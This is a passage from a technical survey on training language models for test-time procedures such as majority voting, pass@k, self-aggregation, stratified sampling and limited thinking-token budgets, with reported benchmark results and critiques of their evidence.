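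Written-out reasoning causes another difficulty, because a vote depends on the total probability of the correct answer over every possible line of reasoning, but a training example contains only one. Ousherovitch and Tewari use the probability of that one solution as $p$. Taken literally, this would make $p$ tiny for any long solution. For example, 100 tokens with a probability of 95% each have a joint probability of about 0.6%. Nearly every example would then have a weight close to $m$, and the voting loss would be little more than ordinary imitation with larger steps.

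### Results with Mistral-7B

For pass@N, Ousherovitch and Tewari trained versions of Mistral-7B for 4, 16 and 64 attempts, using the final answers to MATH problems without the solutions. The version for 64 gained about eight points in pass@64 and lost about two in pass@1. The version for 4 did best at 4 attempts, the version for 16 at 8, 16 and 32, and the version for 64 at 64. Many of the gaps between neighbouring versions are well within the standard errors of about two points, but the order matches the theory.

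For voting, they trained on full solutions.

| Training | One response | 8 votes | 16 votes | 64 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.9% | 23.3% | 23.6% | 23.9% |
| For 8 votes | 22.2% | 24.8% | 25.4% | 25.7% |
| For 16 votes | 22.4% | 25.2% | 25.9% | 26.2% |
| For 64 votes | 21.4% | 23.7% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

All three specialised models beat ordinary fine-tuning at 64 votes, but the largest gain is 2.3 points and each score again has a standard error of about two points. The model trained for 16 votes also beat the one trained for 64 at every number of votes. Ousherovitch and Tewari suggest that the 16-vote model had a less noisy gradient or a better-chosen threshold. The table is therefore weak evidence that the training objective should match the exact number of votes.

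Reinforcement learning gave a somewhat larger difference. With 16 votes, the ordinarily trained model scored 19.2%, the model trained for four votes scored 23.0%, and the model trained for eight votes scored 20.9%. But with eight votes, all three scored within half a point of each other. For pass@k, a model trained for 16 attempts solved 40.0% of problems in 32 attempts, compared with 35.8% after ordinary training.

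In a smaller experiment, Ousherovitch and Tewari added the missing competitor to training directly. At each position in a correct solution, they sampled four alternative tokens and trained the model to score the correct one higher. With 64 votes, this model's accuracy was 18.2%, compared with 17.6% for the fixed-threshold model and 16.2% for ordinary fine-tuning, although its single-response accuracy was the lowest of the three. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that lowering a strong competitor's probability can help a majority vote without improving the average response.

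They also trained ProtGPT2, a model that generates protein sequences, for best-of-N. In one task, the artificial reward had a low peak that was easy to reach and a higher one beyond a region of bad scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning settled on the low peak and scored 3.2 with one sample, while training for the best of eight scored 9.8. In a second task, the model had to counterbalance a given protein's hydrophobicity, its tendency to repel water, by answering a high value with a low one and vice versa. Training for the best of two lowered the single-sample score from 7.3 to 5.4 but raised the expected best of 32 from 8.9 to 10.0. Training for several samples therefore lowered single-sample quality only in the second task, where ordinary training had not become stuck.

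### Using the majority answer as a label

All the voting methods above use the true answer during training, but test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) does not. The model answers an unlabelled question many times, and training rewards the responses that agree with the majority. Unlike a voting objective, TTRL therefore trains the model to agree with its own vote rather than to make the vote correct.

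If the majority is wrong, TTRL can entrench the error. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses a simplified version in which the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it. With too little exploration, almost every starting policy ends up dominated by the answer that was most probable at first. The correct answer can then disappear from the samples, so no later checker can recover it. Exploration that treats all answers alike can keep a correct minority answer available, but it cannot make that answer the majority because it preserves the ranking of the answers.

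In TTRL experiments on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a sufficiently strong bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and raised pass@32, but pass@1 was lower than without the bonus. Collapse improves single responses on problems where the initial majority is right.

This is probably why TTRL works as well as it does. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) report an average gain of 20.4 points over the untrained models, across 42 combinations of model and benchmark. They point out that even a wrong label gives a partly useful signal when errors are scattered. If 25% of responses give the wrong answer that wins the vote, 20% the correct one and 55% other wrong answers, training correctly discourages the 55%. But it also rewards the 25% and penalises the 20%, so a concentrated error can grow.

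The paper's own method, CoRE, also considers how similar the lines of reasoning are and how confident the model was in each response. This allows eight responses with the correct answer to beat 24 with a wrong one, but if confidence doesn't favor the smaller group, its responses must support each other about 3.3 times as strongly as those in the larger group. CoRE's average gain was 21.7 points, only slightly more than with plain voting. The difference was larger where the vote was unreliable. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, majority labels lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 23.5% to 21.2%, while CoRE raised it to 28.7%.

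### Letting the model combine its attempts

Voting uses only the final answers and discards the reasoning, although a wrong solution may contain correct steps. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, have the model combine whole solutions instead:

1. Draw $N$ solutions to the problem.
2. Form $N$ random groups of $K$ solutions each.
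3. Show the model the problem and one group at a time, and ask for an improved solution. This gives $N$ new solutions.
4. Repeat the grouping and rewriting, then return one of the final solutions at random.

With $N=16$, $K=4$ and ten rounds, this procedure raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on AIME 2025 from 43.9% to 73.2%. Majority voting with the same number of generated solutions reached 68.3%. On LiveCodeBench, where voting is impractical because two programs are rarely identical, the procedure raised accuracy from 49.6% to 56.7%. Voting was slightly better on SuperGPQA, whose questions are multiple-choice.

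Over successive rounds, the average accuracy of the solutions moved towards the pool's pass@N. Aggregation thus benefits from a varied initial pool, as best-of-N does, but it also needs a model that can recognise a good solution among bad ones and use it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains neither ability directly. Venkatraman and colleagues trained the same Qwen model this way on 16,000 mathematics problems and about 12,000 reasoning puzzles. When both models used the ten-round procedure, the trained model did worse than the original on four of five test sets. They attribute this to a mismatch between training prompts, which contain only a problem, and aggregation prompts, which also contain candidate solutions.

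Their remedy is to include both kinds of prompt in training. For the aggregation prompts, the reference model first generates a set $S$ of four candidate solutions, and training maximises

$$\mathbb E_{S\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,S)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

with an optional KL penalty. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can do this, because the candidates are simply part of the prompt. After the same 300 training steps, the aggregation-aware model beat the ordinarily trained one on all five test sets and the original model on four. AIME 2025 was the exception. It also improved markedly on programming, although the training data contained no programming problems.

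This is the kind of comparison inference-aware training needs because it applies the same procedure to every model. But it covers only one four-billion-parameter model, and the training differs from deployment in two ways. In training, the candidates come from the fixed reference model, whereas at deployment the trained model writes them itself. Training also rewards the model for correct first attempts, even if a less reliable but more unusual attempt would have been more useful to combine with others.

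*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) addresses both differences with a method called ParaGator. It trains the generation stage for pass@k, so that the attempts complement one another, and the aggregation stage for pass@1, because the user sees one final answer. Both stages learn from the current model's own attempts. Aggarwal and colleagues report that ParaGator outperformed existing parallel reasoning methods on competition mathematics and scientific problems.

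Pass@k only approximates how useful a set of solutions is to an aggregator. It gives full credit to a set with one correct solution and seven persuasive wrong ones, even though an aggregator may well choose a wrong one. Voting accuracy would give that set no credit if the wrong solutions agreed. The better the model is at judging solutions, the closer the ideal objective for generation should be to pass@k.

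### One response from each of several policies

All these methods draw their first attempts from a single distribution, which limits how reliably the attempts can differ. Mahajan and colleagues illustrate this with five approaches to a problem. Even if a policy uses each one equally often, five independent samples will include all five approaches less than 4% of the time. Mahajan and colleagues therefore train $k$ policies together and draw one response from each, which they call stratified sampling. If policy $i$ solves a problem with probability $p_i$, the batch contains a correct response with probability

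$$1-\prod_{i=1}^k(1-p_i).$$

Suppose each of five policies always solves a different fifth of the problems and never solves the rest. Taking one response from each policy solves every problem, while taking five responses, each from a policy chosen independently at random, solves only $1-0.8^5$, or 67%, of them on average.

The policies share one language model, and each has its own LoRA adapter. Training credits one correct response in each batch, chosen at random if there are several. With $c$ correct responses out of $k$, that response gets an advantage of $1-c/k$ and the others get 0. Only the adapter that produced the credited response is updated, and its advantage is largest when every other response is wrong. The adapters can therefore specialise without an explicit reward for being different.

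The table compares five adapters with a single policy that had the same training signal and the same number of responses per problem (five). The arithmetic task used very small separate networks instead of adapters.

| Task | pass@1, one policy | pass@1, five policies | pass@5, one policy | pass@5, five policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 93.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 99.7% |
| Knights and knaves (logic) | 56.8% | 39.8% | 90.6% | 93.2% |
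| 4×4 Sudoku | 40.9% | 34.6% | 74.2% | 80.3% |
| GSM-Symbolic (word problems) | 52.1% | 56.6% | 85.5% | 90.4% |

The Sudoku result is the best supported, because Mahajan and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations for it. Giving the single policy an adapter five times as large left its pass@5 at 74.2%. The jointly trained policies also did better than five policies trained independently with the same total computation, and better than five responses from randomly chosen members of the trained population. When each adapter gave its most probable response, exactly one of the five was correct on 44% of puzzles, and all five were correct on only 6%.

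Part of the gain depends on how training assigns credit. The leave-one-out advantage of Tang and colleagues gives no signal when two responses are correct. With it, the five policies led by only 2.5 points on Sudoku, with a standard error of 1.3. The lead also shrank to 2.2 points with eight policies and eight responses. The Sudoku model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest model in the study had eight billion.

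Stratified policies also depend heavily on an exact checker. In the 44% of Sudoku puzzles that only one adapter solves, the correct answer would get one vote out of five, so majority voting would usually miss it or choose it only by luck. A system that gives a single response would have to rely on one specialised adapter, which solves far fewer problems than the ordinary policy on the logic task. Mahajan and colleagues leave voting and selection by a learned verifier to future work.

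### Released products

Companies also sell modes that explore several lines of reasoning for each request. When Google released Deep Think in its Gemini app in 2025, it said that the mode generates many ideas in parallel and can combine them. It also mentioned new reinforcement learning techniques that encourage the model to use these extended reasoning paths. This suggests that Google trained the model with the longer procedure in mind, but Google did not say in the announcement whether the reward depended on the combined answer, as it does in aggregation-aware training.

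A product's performance doesn't show whether its model was specially trained either, because a procedure can help a great deal without such training. Venkatraman and colleagues applied their procedure to Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper Google model, through its public interface, which provides only summaries of the model's reasoning. The procedure raised the model's score on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from 37.8% to 59.3%, which was higher than Gemini 3 Deep Think's score, and it cost about a tenth as much as Deep Think.

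## Training for a limited number of thinking tokens

A system can use its computation for one long chain of reasoning instead of several attempts. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and every token takes time and costs money. A provider may therefore cap the number of thinking tokens, or interrupt the model when the service is busy.

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only the answer at the end of the chain of thought, so a model that stops early may have no answer to give. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, ran out of tokens on 60 competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the model never finished a response. It ran out 95% of the time with 8,000 tokens and 7% of the time with 64,000.

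A system can force a model to answer by cutting off its thinking and adding a cue for the final answer. At 4,000 tokens, this raised accuracy by 56 points on GPQA-Diamond's science questions but by only nine on AIME's competition problems. The model could often answer the science questions long before it stopped thinking, but usually not the competition problems.

### Reward averaged over cut-off points

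Suppose a system allows 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 thinking tokens, each equally often, and a developer can choose between two models.

| Model | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Steady | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.57 |

Training at full length favours the late model, although the steady model solves nearly twice as many problems in this system. If the requests that get less than the full 4,000 tokens are split equally between the smaller budgets, the late model is better only when more than 71% of requests get the full amount.

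Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, train directly for this average:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{z\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{m}P_j\,r(x,z_{\le b_j})\Big].$$

Here $z_{\le b_j}$ is the first $b_j$ tokens of the chain, $P_j$ is the probability of that budget, and $r$ is the average correctness of the answers the model gives when it has to stop there.

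A token can affect only the answers at later cut-offs, so its return is the sum of $P_jr$ over those cut-offs. Suppose a chain gives a wrong answer at 1,000 tokens and a correct one at 2,000 and 4,000. If the three budgets are equally likely, tokens in the first two segments have a return of 2/3, and tokens in the last segment have a return of 1/3.

The method then subtracts a baseline that reflects how good the chain's answer already was. This baseline is the average reward at earlier cut-offs, weighted towards recent ones and multiplied by the probability of the remaining budgets. If the weight halves with each step back, the baseline is 0 for the second segment and 0.22 for the last. Subtracting it leaves 0.67 for the second segment, where the model found the answer, and 0.11 for the last. Near the start of a chain, where there are few earlier rewards, the method relies more on a second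 baseline, the average return of a group of chains for the same problem.

Qi and colleagues also train the final answering step separately, with equal weight on every cut-off. They tested the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with cut-offs at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. They averaged the scores over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens | Average over 32 budgets up to 8,000 |
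|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 39.8% |
| GRPO | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| New method, thinking rewarded only at 8,000 | 52.7% | 44.9% |
| New method, equal weight on four cut-offs | 52.5% | 46.0% |

Of the three-point gain over GRPO across budgets, 1.9 points remain when training rewards the thinking only at full length. These points come from the better baseline and from training the answers separately, still at all four cut-offs. Averaging the thinking reward over budgets adds only 1.1 points, but it barely lowers the score at full length.

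Qi and colleagues argue that raising the average should also raise full-length accuracy, because the average is a lower bound on full-length accuracy when the model extracts answers perfectly. But raising a lower bound doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. In the example, moving from the late model to the steady one raises the average from 0.30 to 0.57 but lowers full-length accuracy from 0.9 to 0.7.

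The method transfers well to unseen budgets within its training range, since most of the 32 test budgets were not training cut-offs. These tests do not cover budgets above 8,000 tokens. A version trained with eight cut-offs up to 16,000 tokens also beat GRPO, but this does not test transfer to longer budgets, because 16,000 was one of the training cut-offs. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) extends the approach by giving the model its budget as an input.

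### Reward for steady progress

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, divide a chain of thought into episodes, which begin at phrases such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". They examined a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In solutions with 41 to 45 episodes, accuracy did not rise steadily with each episode and sometimes fell.

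A falling accuracy curve can be misleading if chains drop out when they finish. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) found that accuracy among unfinished chains fell after about 2,000 tokens because the mix of chains changed. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the chains still running gained 8.5 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 20 points with a seven-billion-parameter one. Qu and colleagues grouped solutions by their total number of episodes, so a changing mix of unfinished chains doesn't explain their result.

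Their method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), adds a bonus for progress to the reward for a correct final answer. If $J_j$ is the probability of answering correctly when forced to stop after episode $j$, the progress made by that episode is

$$J_j-J_{j-1}.$$

If the method summed this bonus along a chain, the intermediate success probabilities would cancel, leaving only the final one minus the initial one. The total would then favour the late model (0.9) over the steady one (0.7). The method instead starts each episode from a context that an earlier version of the model wrote, and rewards only the immediate improvement. Qi and colleagues criticise this as greedy because an episode gets no credit for helping a later episode succeed.

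The reinforcement learning version approximates this objective. It cuts a chain after a random number of episodes, then samples some responses that answer at once and others that continue thinking. Continuing earns a larger bonus when it leads to better answers than stopping. The bonus applies to the whole continuation, which makes the gradient noisier than separate rewards for each episode would, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge.

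With a budget of 16,000 tokens, MRT raised the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 44.9% to 47.1%, while GRPO raised it to 46.0%. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had already undergone reinforcement learning, MRT raised accuracy from 54.5% to 55.9%, and GRPO raised it to 55.0%. Qu and colleagues describe MRT's gains as two to three times those of ordinary training, but its accuracy is only about one point higher than GRPO's. Qi and colleagues report a higher AIME 2024 score than MRT's, 32.7% against 30.3%, but the two experiments used different training data and token limits.

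To compare budgets, Qu and colleagues measure regret against an ideal model that is always right immediately. Regret divided by the budget is one minus the average accuracy up to that budget, so it measures the same thing as Qi and colleagues' average. MRT had the lowest regret on AIME 2025 at every budget from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, and also when they extended thinking to 32,768. The result at 32,768 is weaker evidence of transfer to longer budgets than it seems, because half of that average comes from budgets within the training range. An early lead would still show even if the methods performed equally afterwards.

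### Training to obey a stated length

Asking a model to use a certain number of thinking tokens often fails. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 thinking tokens when asked for 256 and 735 when asked for 1,024.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, train a model to follow such requests. Each training prompt ends with an instruction to think for $n^*$ tokens, where $n^*$ is a random number from 100 to 4,000. A response of $n$ tokens earns

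$$\mathbf 1\{\text{correct}\}-\alpha\,|n^*-n|,\qquad \alpha=0.0003,$$

so missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3. A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum. A correct answer earns $\alpha(n^*-n)+0.5$, limited to between 0 and 1, and a wrong one earns nothing. With the same $\alpha$, a correct answer earns 0.5 at the limit, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens shorter and 0.2 if it is 1,000 tokens longer. GRPO gives the whole response one score, so neither version identifies which part of the reasoning helped.

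At targets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 points more accurate than a method that controls length by cutting off or prolonging an untrained model's thinking. On AIME 2025, the exact-length version scored 12.3% with 1,024 tokens and 22.5% at its longer main setting. The same starting model, trained with a 4,000-token limit but no length control, scored 25.4%.

L1's average length on mathematics was within about 3% of the target, but responses that are too long and too short cancel out in this average. The root-mean-square error, in which they don't cancel, was 18%. It rose to 31% on general reasoning and 43% on general knowledge, so length control transfers only partly to other subjects. Another 500 training steps reduced all three errors but slightly lowered accuracy at long targets. The main test targets, from 512 to 3,600 tokens, were all within the training range.

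A company has also used the method to train its model. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using both L1 rewards with five limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

### Penalties that remove needed reasoning

A developer who only wants shorter answers can subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every token. Qu and colleagues tried a length penalty on DeepScaleR-1.5B, and average accuracy fell by 3.7 points. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a penalty of 0.005 per token cut a one-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to school mathematics problems from 78 tokens to 29 and its accuracy from 53.9% to 35.6%.

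The second result is an improvement under the reward used for training. The average reward rose from $0.539-0.005\times78.4=0.15$ before training to 0.21 afterwards, because using fewer tokens raised it more than losing correct answers lowered it. The experiment therefore shows that a large penalty can reduce accuracy, but not that every penalty must.

A single limit is also hard to set for all problems, because a tight one cuts reasoning that hard problems need, while a loose one rarely affects easy problems (*LEAD*, 2026). *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead sets the target to the median length of correct responses to the same problem, and puts most of the penalty on steps that contribute little. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) bases each token's penalty on how much information it carries. Both methods must identify useful reasoning,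 which is harder than counting tokens.

### When deployment allows more tokens than training

Developers usually cap the length of training responses to save computation, and a response that reaches the cap without an answer gets no reward. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that models still behave as if the cap applied after it is raised. Qwen3.5-4B, trained with a cap of about 4,000 tokens, scored 34.8 points above the untrained model on AIME at that budget but 30.2 points below it at 64,000. At the larger budget it wrote about 5,000 tokens on average, compared with 27,000 before training. Two other model families showed the same reversal.

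The next table gives AIME accuracy for several versions trained with a cap of 8,000 thinking tokens. Each version comes from one training run, and most scores have a margin of error of about ten points.

| Training | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| GRPO | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| GRPO with a stronger KL penalty | 32.4% | 57.5% | 69.4% | 70.1% |
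| GRPO on easier problems | 20.7% | 52.7% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| GRPO with forced answers at the cap | 7.0% | 31.6% | 66.1% | 77.2% |

No version kept both the full gain at 8,000 tokens and the original accuracy at 64,000. However, the forced-answer version was trained to answer when cut off, and the tests did not force an answer at the limit. It might do better at 8,000 tokens if tested the way it was trained.

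The cause also applies outside reinforcement learning. When Zavidnyi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on correct solutions cut off at 4,096 tokens, its accuracy at 64,000 tokens fell to 40.4%, whereas fine-tuning on solutions that ended naturally within that length left it at 83.0%. Making the model trained with the 4,000-token cap think longer did not restore its lost accuracy on AIME either.

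The effect can be useful on other tasks. On LiveCodeBench's programming problems, the version trained with a cap of 8,000 tokens scored only one point below the untrained model at 64,000, and its average output fell from 38,000 tokens to 8,000.

Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest training with several token budgets but don't test the idea. Qi and colleagues' method and L1 both train this way, but most of their evidence is for budgets within the training range. *e3* (2025) reports better results beyond the training budget when problem difficulty and the token limit change together during training. It found that a short limit discourages exploration on hard problems and a long limit encourages too much exploration on easy ones.

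### Several short chains or one long one

A model can also split a fixed number of tokens across several shorter attempts. If the success rates in the first table apply to every problem and an exact checker is available, the steady model solves 70% of problems with one chain of 4,000 tokens, 84% with two of 2,000 and 87% with four of 1,000. The late model solves 90% with one long chain and none with shorter ones. Splitting helps less without a checker. For example, voting between two answers that are each correct 60% of the time is no more accurate than using one, if ties are broken at random.

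*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divided fixed token budgets among one, two, five or ten attempts and compared pass@k. More attempts helped only once each had enough tokens to make progress, and newer models generally gained less from them. For majority voting, Aggarwal and Welleck found that longer chains almost always beat more chains at the same total length. Qu and colleagues often found that more votes beat a longer chain on harder questions, but their votes shared one shortened chain, so each extra vote used few tokens.

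The choice also depends on the hardware. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared eight attempts by a non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B with one attempt by its reasoning version. Accuracy differed by at most 1.3 points on three programming benchmarks, and neither version was consistently ahead. The eight attempts took less than half as long as the single reasoning attempt on one benchmark, but the reasoning attempt was 1.6 times faster on another.

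Training can change the best split between chain length and number of votes. *ExpThink* (2026) trains for shorter chains, which allows more votes within the same token total. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising up to 512 votes, where it reached 50%. This method still trains for length first and chooses the number of samples separately. A joint objective would reward the voted answer under a fixed token total, so that training also optimizes chain length.

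The compute needed for training is another reason to keep chains short. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), one reinforcement learning step with responses of about 100,000 tokens took around four hours on 256 Nvidia A100 processors. The paper therefore spreads further reasoning over parallel threads that repeatedly check and revise their own solutions, and generates over ten times as many tokens in total as training could handle in one chain.
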